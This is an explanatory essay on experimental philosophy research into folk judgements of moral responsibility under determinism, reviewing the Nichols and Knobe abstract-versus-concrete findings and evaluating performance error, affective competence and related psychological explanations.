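# Performance Error, Affective Competence and Concrete Competence as Explanations of Folk Responsibility Judgements

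## The conflicting answers that the models try to explain

Folk responsibility judgements are the judgements that people without training in philosophy make about whether someone deserves blame or praise for an action. Philosophers and psychologists have run experiments on them since the early 2000s, mostly about whether anyone could deserve blame if earlier events had made every human decision inevitable. Most lay people say no when asked in general terms, but many say that a man in such a world who murders his wife and children is fully responsible. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, the philosophers Nichols and Knobe (2007) compared these answers and described three psychological models that might explain the conflict: performance error, affective competence and concrete competence. They leaned towards a hybrid model.

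### Determinism, and why ordinary opinion about it matters

Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature make every event inevitable, including human decisions. In the classic illustration by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a mind that knew all the laws of nature and the whole state of the universe at one moment could work out everything that would ever happen. The contemporary philosopher Peter van Inwagen defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws, logically entails the complete description of the world at any other time.

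Determinism in this sense does not mean that people act against their will, or that their deliberation is idle. If a woman in a deterministic world weighs up soup and salad and orders the soup, she orders it because she weighed them up. Her weighing had causes, those causes had earlier causes, and the chain runs back past her birth. (Some people read determinism as if wants and decisions had no effect on what anyone does, a mistake that researchers call bypassing.)

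An agent is morally responsible for an action if they can deserve blame or praise for it. Compatibilism is the view that determinism does not rule out moral responsibility, and incompatibilism is the view that it does. Some incompatibilists, known in this debate as libertarians, hold that people are responsible and that determinism must therefore be false. Others, the sceptics, hold that nobody is responsible. Free will is usually understood as the kind of control over one's actions that responsibility requires, but a philosopher can consistently hold that determinism would rule out free will and not responsibility. This distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because some measure judgements about free will and others measure judgements about responsibility.

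Compatibilists and incompatibilists have both claimed that ordinary opinion supports them. Robert Kane, a libertarian, wrote in 1999 that most people begin as "natural incompatibilists" and that it takes "the clever arguments of philosophers" to talk them out of it. Susan Wolf recommended a compatibilist theory partly because it seemed to fit the whole range of our intuitions about responsibility, and William Lycan called compatibilism "the default position". In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) collected these remarks and pointed out that the two camps could not both be right, and that neither could claim to know, because nobody had systematically tested what ordinary people think.

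Nahmias and colleagues thought that surveys of untrained people could shift the burden of proof in the debate over free will, though not show whether determinism really excludes responsibility. Libertarians in particular hold that freedom requires a special kind of undetermined causation in human decisions, and they tend to justify this requirement by appealing to our ordinary idea of freedom. If ordinary people require no such thing, the justification fails. Nahmias and colleagues also take from the philosopher Alfred Mele the worry that a theory of free will at odds with what most people say about particular cases may turn out to describe "a philosophical fiction". Everyone who blames and punishes uses the word "responsibility", and a theory that departs from their use of it may be about something else.

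Cova and Kitano (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, explain why the disagreement matters in practice. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen had argued in 2004 that neuroscience would spread a deterministic picture of the mind and so lead the public to give up the idea that criminals deserve to suffer. Their prediction depends on natural incompatibilism, the claim that lay people's notion of responsibility is incompatible with determinism. If natural compatibilism is true, people could accept the neuroscience and go on blaming much as before.

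### A robbery predicted before the robber's birth

Nahmias and colleagues found early on that they could not use the word "determinism", because students who tried to define it wrote things like "the lack of free will". Anyone who understands the word that way will find determinism incompatible with free will by definition. So the team told stories about deterministic worlds without using the word or mentioning fate or constraint.

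In the first story, people in the next century discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that predicts everything with perfect accuracy. In March 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces from the laws and the current state of the world that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. The participants were undergraduates at Florida State University who had not studied the free will problem. The researchers first asked them whether the scenario was possible, and most said no, for reasons ranging from quantum theory to the amount of data the computer would need. The researchers then told them to suppose the scenario was true anyway and asked each only one test question, so that nobody could adjust one answer to match another.

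| What Jeremy does | Participants who said he acts of his own free will | Participants who said he deserves blame or praise |
|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% of 21 | 83% of 18 |
| Saves a child from a burning building | 68% of 22 | 88% of 18 |
| Goes jogging | 79% of 19 | not asked |

The researchers included the cases of saving the child and jogging because they suspected that dislike of the robbery might lead people to hold Jeremy responsible and so hide the effect of determinism. If so, the figures should have fallen when the act was admirable or trivial, but there was no statistically significant fall. This is early evidence against giving emotion too large a part, though it is limited because the jogging question concerned only free will, and people are not usually blamed or praised for jogging.

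Other students answered whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise, and this time the answers depended on the act. 67 per cent said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but 62 per cent said he could not have chosen to leave the child, and 57 per cent said he could not have chosen to skip his run. So for rescue and jogging, most students in one group said Jeremy had free will and most in another said he had no alternative, which suggests that a fair number had noticed what the story implied.

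Because a computer's forecast might draw attention to prediction and away from causes, the second story dropped the computer. Identical twins, Fred and Barney, grow up in different families in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Fred learns to value money above all and keeps a lost wallet, while Barney learns to value honesty and returns one. Of 34 participants, 76 per cent said that both men acted of their own free will. Among 35 others, 60 per cent blamed Fred and 64 per cent praised Barney. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues added a third story in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), in which the universe starts again and again from identical conditions and a woman named Jill steals the same necklace every time. Cova and Kitano report that 66 per cent attributed free will to her and 77 per cent attributed responsibility.

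In 2005, the four authors, two compatibilists and two incompatibilists, concluded that most people do not give the answers Kane's claim predicts. They did not conclude that people are compatibilists, because each time a sizeable minority had given the opposite answer.

### Universe A and Universe B

Nichols and Knobe accepted these findings but suspected that they were incomplete. Every scenario described a particular person doing a particular thing, often something bad. University seminars tend to raise the question in the abstract, so the students Kane had listened to may have been answering a different kind of question.

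Their participants, undergraduates at the University of Utah, all read the same description of two universes. In Universe A everything, back to the very beginning, is "completely caused by whatever happened before it". When John decides to have French fries at lunch, his decision had to happen, given everything that came before it. In Universe B everything except human decisions is caused in this way. Mary also chooses French fries, but with exactly the same past she could have ordered something else. The students then said which universe was more like ours, and over 90 per cent chose Universe B.

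Each student then received one of two questions at random. In the abstract condition, students were asked whether it is possible in Universe A for a person to be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. In the concrete condition, students read about Bill, a man in Universe A who wants a life with his secretary and concludes that he must first get rid of his wife and three children. Before leaving on a business trip, he sets up a device in the basement that burns down the house with the family inside. When asked whether Bill is fully morally responsible for killing them, 72 per cent said yes.

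The two majorities contradict each other, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible then Bill cannot be. Each student answered only one question, so no single student gave contradictory answers. But random assignment should make the groups alike, and if 72 per cent of such students would say yes about Bill and 86 per cent would say no to the general question, at least 58 per cent would give both answers if asked the questions separately. That minimum is rough because the groups were small, but the conflict seems to lie within people and not only between them. Nichols and Knobe later showed 19 students both questions, told them that the usual answers were inconsistent, and asked which claim they agreed with most. Ten chose the claim that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, and nine chose the claim that Bill is.

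The story of Bill's fire is long, and readers might forget that he lives in Universe A. To test this, Nichols and Knobe cut the story to one sentence in which Bill, still in Universe A, kills his family with a knife to pursue his secretary. Now 50 per cent said it was possible that he was fully responsible. In a comparison involving 41 students, that was still significantly more than the share who gave a compatibilist answer to the abstract question, but it was well below the 72 per cent for the longer story. The wording cannot easily account for the drop, since the short version asked only whether Bill was possibly responsible, which should be easier to grant than that he is responsible. Some students may have lost track of the determinism in the longer story, or the planned fire may be more appalling. Either way, the size of the gap between abstract and concrete answers depends a good deal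 on how the experimenter tells the story.

They also tested the contrast without an imaginary universe, following suggestions from the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants read about a genetic condition that leads people to do horrible things, and about a cheap pill that now counteracts it. Some then rated whether people who had the condition before the pill existed could be morally responsible for what they did. Others read that Bill had the condition before the pill existed and killed his wife and children to be with his secretary, and rated his moral responsibility. Participants who answered the general question again gave significantly lower ratings. A genetic condition in some people is very different from determinism about everything, so this result does not bear directly on compatibilism. But it makes it unlikely that the gap depends on details of the earlier scenario, such as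 French fries or Universe A.

Nichols and Knobe conceded that any one-paragraph account of determinism may tilt people's answers, and that a different account might have moved the 86 per cent up or down. But both groups had read the same paragraph, so the paragraph by itself cannot explain why they differed. The question about Bill differs from the abstract question both because it concerns a specific man and a specific act and because the act is revolting. The first results cannot show which of these features caused the difference in answers. To separate them, Nichols and Knobe went on to compare two specific acts, a rape and a tax fraud.

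### How well the difference has held up

All of these early samples were small groups of American students. A result of 15 out of 18 people (83 per cent) is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 59 to 96 per cent. Samples this small can still show a large difference between two conditions, but the individual percentages are unreliable.

Most people outside Utah also give the incompatibilist answer to the abstract question. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Universe A and B text to 231 undergraduates in four places. The share who denied that anyone in Universe A could be fully responsible was 75 per cent in the United States, 72 per cent in India, 63 per cent in Hong Kong and 68 per cent in Colombia, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most students in each sample also thought our own universe was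 like Universe B. The minority who thought it was like Universe A were much more likely to say that people there could be fully responsible, and 61 per cent of them gave this compatibilist answer. Sarkissian and colleagues acknowledge that university students everywhere have had some exposure to Western ideas. More importantly here, they asked only the abstract question, so their study doesn't show whether answers to the concrete question are also similar across cultures.

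They also review attempts to explain the abstract answer as an accident of phrasing. One proposal is that the word "fully" sets the bar too high, but participants gave similar answers when Adina Roskies and Nichols asked whether people in a deterministic universe should still be morally blamed, and when researchers asked about free will. Another is that the phrase "had to happen" sounds like fate, but most people still gave incompatibilist answers when a later study removed that language. These results don't settle whether participants understood the determinism they were reading about, which is a separate dispute.

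*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) provides cross-cultural evidence for the other half of the conflict. Participants judged a particular perpetrator, who in some versions had no alternative and in others was not the ultimate source of the act. They generally held the perpetrator responsible in both cases. Participants who scored higher on cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking one's first answer, were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism. So incompatibilist majorities on the general question and compatibilist majorities on a particular wrongdoer both appear in several cultures, though in separate studies with different materials.

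The best direct test of the difference itself comes from the X-Phi Replicability Project, in which 20 research teams re-ran 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015. In *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues list both Nichols and Knobe's first study and the supercomputer study among the successful replications. The replications were generally larger than the originals, with a median of 183 participants against 85, and most recruited workers online, so the finding probably does not depend on using undergraduates as participants. However, a replication can count as successful just by finding a statistically significant difference in the original direction, which does not guarantee a gap as wide as the one in Utah.

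Cova and colleagues class the replication of the study about Jill's necklace as unsuccessful. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the share of participants who said Jill acted freely was notably lower than the original 66 per cent. The entry still presents the contrast between abstract and concrete questions as a framing effect that complicates any simple verdict on what lay people think.

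Researchers agree on the data but disagree about what people believe. Sarkissian and colleagues take the abstract answers to show a robust leaning towards incompatibilism, which they note most professional philosophers reject. Cova and Kitano survey much the same literature and conclude that most people are natural compatibilists. Choosing between these views requires deciding whether the abstract answers, the concrete answers or neither express how people really judge responsibility.

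### Competence, performance and the models

Nichols and Knobe approach that choice with a distinction from linguistics between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, a tired native speaker of English might say, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." She knows that a verb agrees with its subject, and she would correct the sentence if a friend repeated it back to her. Tiredness kept her from applying what she knew, so she made a performance error. A speaker of a dialect in which "the keys is" is regular could say the same sentence without making an error. To tell the two cases apart, one would need to know what rules each speaker has, or how each talks when rested.

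Judgements of responsibility raise the same difficulty. Competence here means the underlying system or criteria by which a person makes such judgements. It may be a tacit theory, a body of information that guides judgement without the person having to state or notice it. A performance error is a judgement that departs from the person's competence because something interfered with applying it. When a student says that Bill is fully responsible, she may be applying her criteria, or something may have interfered. A performance error can still be a correct judgement, just as a tired shopkeeper who makes two mistakes in adding up a bill may still reach the right total. Nor would showing that an answer reflects competence show that it is correct, because the criteria themselves might be bad.

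On the performance error model, people have an incompatibilist tacit theory of responsibility, but their emotional response to a crime like Bill's stops them from applying it properly. On the affective competence model, people normally assign responsibility through emotional responses, so their verdict on Bill expresses their competence, while their abstract answer comes from a theory that plays little part in everyday judgement. On the concrete competence model, people judge particular agents and acts through a process that needs no emotion and cannot handle the general question. This process may be a fast, automatic module with no access to their beliefs about determinism. Nichols and Knobe found a hybrid model especially plausible. On this model, emotion is part of the ordinary competence, but that competence is still incompatibilist, and people give compatibilist answers about Bill because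 emotion has also led them to misapply it.

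## The performance error model, in which emotion distorts judgement

On the performance error model, the abstract answers show what people really think about responsibility, and emotion distorts the answers about Bill. Nichols and Knobe present this as perhaps the most obvious explanation of their results. They think the evidence so far favours the basic idea, though they call the question open.

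### From a vivid wrong to a compatibilist answer

Suppose a woman's tacit theory includes the rule that nobody is responsible for an act that earlier events made inevitable. She reads, with little emotion, about a man in Universe A who keeps a library book. She applies the rule, sees that the man's decision had to happen, and answers that he is not fully responsible. Then she reads about Bill. She is appalled, and her emotion keeps her from applying the rule correctly. She may not check the case against the rule at all, may forget that Bill lives in Universe A, or may see what the rule implies but be unable to accept it. She answers that he is fully responsible. Her theory has not changed, and if someone asked her the general question the next day, she would still say that nobody in Universe A could be responsible.

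Nichols and Knobe say that strong emotion leaves people unable to apply the theory correctly, but they do not say which of these failures occurs. Their illustration comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, who in 1987 quoted at length from a newspaper article about Robert Harris, a man who had murdered innocent people and shown no remorse. Watson then described, in equally chilling detail, the abuse Harris had suffered as a child. Nichols and Knobe think it almost impossible to read all this and then calmly work out what one's theory of responsibility implies. For example, a reader might believe that nobody deserves blame for what an upbringing made inevitable, and conclude from the abuse that Harris's upbringing made his crimes inevitable. Her theory implies that he does not deserve blame, but she may blame him anyway, out of horror and disgust at the murders.

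The Harris case also suggests that strong feeling in general is not enough for the model, since the story of his childhood is likely to arouse pity, which would push a reader towards excusing him. If horror merely stopped students from thinking clearly about Bill, one would expect them to guess and split about evenly. They did split evenly over the one-sentence version, but a clear majority blamed Bill in the longer one. To explain that majority, the model needs an emotion that favours blame, and anger is the natural candidate.

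Nichols and Knobe argue that even the short, obviously invented examples philosophers use can provoke emotions such as anger. They acknowledge that this sounds unlikely, but cite a growing body of experiments which found that emotion plays a role in people's moral intuitions about such cases.

The model predicts that people will give more incompatibilist answers as their emotional response weakens, and no compatibilist answers if they have no emotional response. It also predicts that emotion will matter much less in a universe like B, where the theory already allows people to be responsible, so angry and calm readers should agree. Researchers have tested these predictions by varying how upsetting the crime is and by questioning dementia patients whose emotions are blunted. The compatibilist answers about Jeremy Hall's run and his rescue of the child are somewhat difficult for the model to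 explain, since neither act makes anyone angry. A defender would have to add that admiration also distorts judgement, and find another explanation for the run.

### Emotion from an unrelated source

Some of the best evidence that emotion can distort judgements of responsibility comes from experiments on incidental affect, which is emotion carried over from something unrelated to the case. In an experiment that Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock published in 1998, some participants watched a film clip of a bully beating up a teenager, and others watched a clip of abstract figures. The participants then read stories about negligent people, in what they were told was a separate study of how people assess responsibility. Those who had seen the bully rated the negligent people as more responsible. The bully had nothing to do with the people in the stories, so it is hard to see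 how anger at him could have been a reason to blame them. Nichols and Knobe think the natural interpretation is that the anger biased the participants' reasoning.

The same team soon found a limit to this effect. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) showed 106 undergraduates a clip of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, they told 27 of the students that the attacker had been caught and properly punished, 29 that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and the other 50 nothing about his fate. Another 27 students saw no film. Everyone then judged four stories of carelessness, supposedly for a different study. In one, a parking valet in a hurry leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill. It rolls into a motor scooter, and the rider spends six months in a wheelchair.

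All three groups who watched the film were equally angry, but anger predicted harsher judgements of people like the valet only among students who believed that the attacker had escaped punishment. In that group, differences in anger accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in how much students wanted to blame and punish, compared with 3 per cent or less in each of the other two. Students who thought that the attacker had been punished, and those who had heard nothing about his fate, set punishments partly by how intentional they judged the harm to be. Among those who thought he had escaped punishment, intention no longer predicted punishment once the researchers allowed for anger.

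Goldberg and colleagues concluded that unresolved injustice turns people into "intuitive prosecutors", who have a low threshold for blame until someone has been punished. Their results come close to supporting the performance error model, since they show that anger can distort judgements of responsibility and even crowd out a factor that people would otherwise consider. But equally strong anger did not affect most of the students' judgements, including those of the group that had heard nothing about the attacker's fate. As described by Nichols and Knobe, that group seems most like the angry participants in the 1998 study. The 1998 study compared group averages, while Goldberg and colleagues' study related each student's anger to their own harshness, so the two do not strictly conflict. The 51 per cent is a rough figure, though, because the crucial group had 29 students.

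To test whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher, researchers have hypnotised people to feel disgust at an innocent word, sprayed foul smells into the room or sat participants at filthy desks, and then asked them to judge unrelated wrongs. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 such experiments, including unpublished ones, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* On average, disgusted participants judged wrongs more harshly by d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of disgusted people are harsher than the average undisgusted person, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect.

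Landy and Goodwin treated even 0.11 as an upper limit. The published experiments averaged d = 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, as one would expect if journals mostly accepted positive results. When they used a standard method to estimate the results missing from the published literature and added them in, the effect was -0.01. They also suspected that some of the procedures had aroused disapproval along with disgust. A participant at a greasy desk, for example, may be annoyed with the experimenter who put her there.

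Landy and Goodwin point out that people can feel disgust at insects or rotting meat without thinking that anyone has done wrong, whereas they typically feel anger because they think someone has. This makes disgust the better test of what feeling does by itself. A film of a bully causes anger, but it also makes the viewer think about a culprit and a victim, and the 1998 experiment cannot separate the effect of the anger from the effect of those thoughts.

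One could use this difference to defend the performance error model. Bill's crime surely makes people angry, so weak results for disgust need not count against the model. I think the difference also raises a problem, because people may carry over from the bully to the valet the belief that a wrong has gone unpunished, more than the feeling itself. That would fit what Goldberg and colleagues found. A little evidence points the other way, since Landy and Goodwin report an experiment in which an irritating noise, with no culprit, led people to judge harmful and unfair acts more severely.

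None of these experiments asked about a deterministic universe like Universe A. They measured how severely people rated ordinary wrongs, and a slightly harsher rating of a careless valet is a much smaller change than moving from "nobody can be responsible" to "this man is fully responsible". The studies of incidental affect show at most that emotion can bias judgements of blame, not that it is strong enough to produce the gap between the abstract and concrete answers.

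### Anger at one particular wrongdoer

The model also has to explain why a question about Bill should arouse more anger than a question about people in general. Nichols and Knobe rely on an experiment that they cite as the work of "Smart and Loewenstein", but the correct citation is Small and Loewenstein (2005), *The Devil You Know*. Participants played a game in which each could secretly cooperate with the others or defect. Each player had a secret number. The experimenter put the defectors' numbers into an envelope, and each cooperator could penalise one defector. Some cooperators chose the penalty before drawing a defector's number, and others chose it afterwards.

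Players learned nothing about the defector from the number, but those who had already drawn it imposed heavier penalties. They also reported more anger and blame, and a statistical analysis indicated that the extra anger explained the extra punishment. Small and Loewenstein proposed that people feel emotions of all kinds more strongly toward a particular individual than toward someone not yet picked out. If that is right, the students would be angrier simply because the question is about one man, even before they had read any details of the fire.

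Later results have been less consistent. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, Blanke and Twardawski's plan for a new experiment, peer reviewed in 2024, collects several studies in which identifying offenders helped them. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov expected people to punish identified offenders more and found the opposite. Another team found that people punished identified offenders more leniently for minor offences such as littering. *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Netta Barak-Corren and Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir, reports three experiments on sexual harassment with 3,988 people, who judged offenders less blameworthy and less responsible when they knew the offenders' first names.

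Blanke and Twardawski suspect that the punisher's position explains the difference. In Small and Loewenstein's game the punishers were victims, because the defectors had cost them money. In most of the studies that found leniency, the participants were bystanders. A bystander who learns something about an offender may feel closer to them and start to see their side, while a victim gets angrier. This account fits a study by Tehila Kogut, in which participants who imagined being the victim wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, and participants who took no particular side wanted to punish the identified offender less. The planned experiment would compare victims and bystanders directly.

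Students who read about Bill are bystanders, so by this reasoning giving him a name should, if anything, make them more lenient. That weakens the explanation that Nichols and Knobe took from the envelope experiment but does not refute it, because the later studies compared an identified offender with an unidentified one, and the abstract question about Universe A involves no offender at all. Perhaps a first name softens people towards a man who drops litter but not towards one who kills his children. If so, the horror of the crime produces the anger, and Bill's being a particular person matters only because such a crime needs someone to commit it.

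### The wish to punish

In one variant of the model, emotion makes people want Bill to be guilty, and that wish influences their answer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and Nichols and Knobe support their model with Ziva Kunda's 1990 review of it. People with a stake in a conclusion are less likely to recall some of the relevant information, less likely to believe unwelcome evidence, and less inclined to look for flaws in a conclusion they have no wish to reject. A student judging Bill might therefore forget that Bill's decision was inevitable, doubt that any decision could be, or never question the thought that he is to blame.

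The psychologist Cory Clark and colleagues developed this idea in *Free to Punish* (2014). Most people think that only free actions deserve punishment, so someone who badly wants to punish has a reason to see the act as free. *Are morally good actions ever free?* (Clark, Shniderman and colleagues, 2018) summarises the five studies in the earlier paper as finding that people who learn of an immoral act, and want to punish it, attribute more free will to the agent and believe more strongly that humans in general have free will. The 2018 paper adds that people see more free will in good actions than in neutral ones, though less than in bad ones, so the wish to reward may have a similar but weaker effect. That would help explain why a majority praised Jeremy Hall for his rescue, which a theory about punishment alone could not explain.

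These studies concern free will in our own world. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) extended the account to compatibilist answers with seven studies in *Forget the Folk*. They hypothesised that people say free will and determinism are compatible when they need to in order to keep holding others responsible. The results supported this hypothesis less well than the paper's title might suggest.

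In the first study, 106 undergraduates read that people have free will and are responsible for what they do. They then read a passage arguing either that the universe is deterministic or that it is not. When asked whether all human behaviour could be inevitable if people have free will, 44 per cent of those who had read the deterministic passage said yes, against 21 per cent of the others. Clark and colleagues inferred that the students had felt a threat to responsibility and had removed it by becoming compatibilists. They conceded that the deterministic passage might simply have persuaded some students that the two things are compatible. A further problem is that only 41 per cent of the students who read it understood that, given the same past events, a person would certainly make the same decision.

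The second study came closest to the contrast between the abstract question and the question about Bill. The researchers gave 370 undergraduates one of two scientific accounts of human action. In one, behaviour is inevitable but people still act on their own thoughts and desires. In the other, people can choose among alternatives. Each student then said whether it made sense to hold people responsible in general, to blame a man who had murdered his wife to have an affair with his secretary, or to praise a man who had given 90 per cent of his salary to a children's cancer centre.

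| What the question was about | "Yes" when behaviour is inevitable | "Yes" when people can choose among alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | 34% | 71% |
| The murderer | 42% | 86% |
| The donor | 55% | 79% |

Clark and colleagues had predicted that a particular moral act would make a difference mainly when behaviour was inevitable, because inevitability threatens responsibility, but it made about the same difference under both accounts. The murder did not significantly change the balance of yes and no answers, though fewer students said that they didn't know. Among those who had read that behaviour is inevitable, more would praise the donor than blame the murderer, which is hard to explain by a wish to punish. The 42 per cent who would blame the murderer is also far below the 72 per cent who blamed Bill.

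The third study tested whether the order of two statements matters. Students read that all behaviour is inevitable and that people have free will, in one order or the other, and said whether the second statement could be true if the first was. Compatibility runs both ways, so the order should make no difference. The researchers expected students who read about determinism first to insist on free will, but when the example was a robbery, only 21 per cent of those students gave a compatibilist answer, against 42 per cent of the students who read about free will first. When the example was a man eating pasta, the order made no difference.

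The fourth study repeated the robbery version with 192 students, and the gap shrank to 27 per cent against 21 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Most of these students reported that their belief in free will had influenced their answer, although the instructions had told them to set it aside. A fifth study tested whether compatibilist answers about free will would drop after students read that society can hold people responsible without it. Their ratings changed by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, which was also not significant.

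The last two studies did not ask about free will and determinism together. In one, 65 per cent of 101 online participants leaned towards saying that immaterial souls are compatible with determinism, and those who believed in souls agreed most strongly. In the other, 201 people read the same description of how apes think. Some then read that if apes have free will, so do humans, and the rest read that if apes have free will, humans are not responsible for what they do. The first group agreed more strongly that apes have free will, averaging 69 out of 100 compared with 57 for the second group. This suggests that people judged the evidence by whether they liked its implications.

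The studies give fairly good evidence that people want to believe in free will and that this wish affects their judgements, but much weaker evidence that it produces compatibilist answers. When the order effect ran opposite to the prediction, Clark and colleagues suggested that the students might have been upholding free will in some less obvious way, and that their claim was that people are not rational about it. But if either result would have supported the hypothesis, the one that occurred supports it only a little.

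Clark and colleagues usefully distinguish emotion from motive. Some later experiments found that more upsetting crimes produce few or no extra compatibilist answers. They argue that this is because the mild crimes in those experiments were still wrongs, and people want to hold a wrongdoer responsible even when they are not very upset. This could protect the version of the model based on motive from results that threaten the version based on emotion. But it makes another result harder to explain, because tax fraud is also a wrong, and most of Nichols and Knobe's students gave an incompatibilist answer about a tax cheat in Universe A.

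The variant also fits the rest of the performance error model less well than it first appears to. A performance error is a departure from criteria that people hold, and Clark and colleagues doubt that people have such criteria. They think that lay people have no stable, rigorous notion of free will, only a collection of intuitions that shifts with the setting. If they are right, the wish to punish is not distorting an incompatibilist theory, and the abstract answers are no better a guide to what people really think than the answers about Bill.

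### What follows if the answers about Bill are errors

A performance error can produce the right answer, so Bill may be fully responsible even if the model is correct. But people's answers about him would then not be evidence that he is. If a juror votes to convict because he dislikes the defendant's face, his vote is not evidence of guilt, since he would have voted the same way if the man were innocent. Nichols and Knobe similarly conclude that if anger produces people's compatibilist intuitions, those intuitions are no reason to think that compatibilism is true.

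If the performance error model is correct, it would weaken the case for compatibilism that rests on its fit with our ordinary judgements about cases. It would not affect arguments that start elsewhere, such as the argument that responsibility requires only the ability to act on one's own reasoning without coercion, which people in a deterministic universe could have. The model also gives no reason to discount compatibilist answers that emotion did not produce, such as those of the roughly one student in seven who said, when no crime was described, that people in Universe A could be fully responsible.

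Even if the performance error model were correct, it would not establish incompatibilism, since the ordinary theory may itself be false. Nichols and Knobe say that in attributing an incompatibilist theory to people, they do not mean to privilege it over the processes that lead to compatibilist answers.

One might expect people to recognise an error of this kind once someone points it out, as a tired speaker does on hearing her own sentence repeated. Yet when Nichols and Knobe asked students to choose between the two answers, about half still held Bill responsible. However, the group was very small, and to answer, the students had to think again about Bill stabbing his family, so emotion may have interfered a second time.

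A more basic difficulty is the model's assumption that anger at Bill interferes with judgement. It is easy to accept that anger from the film of the bully interferes, because the film had no bearing on the careless people whom the participants went on to judge. But anger at Bill is a response to the act that the students have to judge, and none of these experiments shows that it should not influence their verdict.

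## The affective competence model, in which emotion is how people normally judge

Many students who read about Bill's fire were probably angry or sickened. According to the affective competence model, people normally use such feelings to judge responsibility, whereas the performance error model treats them as interference. On the affective competence view, a student who felt nothing about the fire would lack something she needed to judge whether Bill was responsible for it. Nichols and Knobe think the performance error model explains their results better, but the philosopher Scott Kimbrough has defended the affective competence model against them.

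### From an emotional reaction to a verdict

Nichols and Knobe propose that people react emotionally to what someone has done, and that this reaction, together with certain other processes, leads to a judgement of responsibility. They do not list the other processes, but ordinary excuses suggest what some of them are. Suppose a woman at a bus stop gets angry when she sees a cyclist knock over an old man. If she then notices that a car forced the cyclist onto the pavement, her anger will fade or turn on the driver, and she won't blame the cyclist. If she sees that he swerved on purpose, she will stay angry and hold him responsible. So the process must take account of whether he acted intentionally and whether anything forced him. The woman doesn't ask whether his decision had causes that began before his birth, and on this model the answer would make no difference to her.

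A student judging Bill goes through the same steps. She is appalled, she knows that he planned the fire and that nobody made him do it, and she answers that he is fully responsible. The general question about Universe A gives her nobody to be angry with, so she must work out an answer from a theory. Nichols and Knobe grant that some people have elaborate theories of responsibility and use them in activities such as writing philosophy papers. On the affective competence model, these theories play no real part when people judge one another.

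Nichols and Knobe compare judging responsibility with using language. A man may insist that nobody should end a sentence with a preposition and then ask, "Who did you go with?" A linguist who wanted to know his grammar would study how he talks and pay little attention to his opinions about syntax. By the same reasoning, a psychologist who wants to know people's criteria for responsibility should study what they say about people like Bill. People's incompatibilist answers to the general question would then show only that they hold a theory that conflicts with how they actually judge.

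The model makes two predictions that researchers can test, at least indirectly. Cases that arouse emotion should reveal people's real criteria, so abstract beliefs about free will should have little effect on whom they blame. People who lack normal emotions should make strange judgements about responsibility. The performance error model suggests instead that such people should apply their theory of responsibility unusually well, because emotion does not interfere.

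### Psychopaths and the rules about pyjamas

Psychopaths generally reason normally and know what society forbids, but they show little guilt or remorse. The psychologist James Blair studied how they think about wrongs using a test for children that Elliot Turiel and his collaborators had developed from the 1970s onwards. The experimenter describes a child hitting another child, or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three or four usually answer that hitting would still be wrong and that wearing pyjamas would be fine. Turiel called wrongs like hitting moral and wrongs like wearing pyjamas to school conventional.

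In 1995 Blair tested whether ten psychopathic prisoners and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter, distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The other prisoners answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths gave the same answers about both kinds of wrong. A later study of children with psychopathic tendencies had similar results. Nichols and Knobe cite this work in support of the affective competence model. They argue that if emotion only interfered with judgement, people with little emotion should be especially impartial, but psychopaths seem to have "trouble understanding what morality is all about".

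Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not understand what makes a moral wrong moral. Neil Levy wrote that for them, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking. But according to *Psychopaths and blame*, the prisoners in Blair's small sample erred in the opposite direction. They tended to deny that any of the acts, from hitting to wearing pyjamas, would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. One possible explanation, unrelated to moral understanding, is that prisoners who want to seem reformed have a reason to be strict about every rule.

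In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of strategic answering by forcing participants to classify wrongs as either moral or conventional. Among the 109 offenders they tested, a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he told the two apart. The following year, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that had used this test or one of five others, and tentatively concluded that any deficits psychopaths have in moral judgement are subtle.

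The test itself is also in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who found that ordinary children no longer told moral wrongs from conventional ones when the two were matched for seriousness. If that is right, Blair's psychopaths may have differed from the other prisoners mainly in how serious they thought breaches of convention were.

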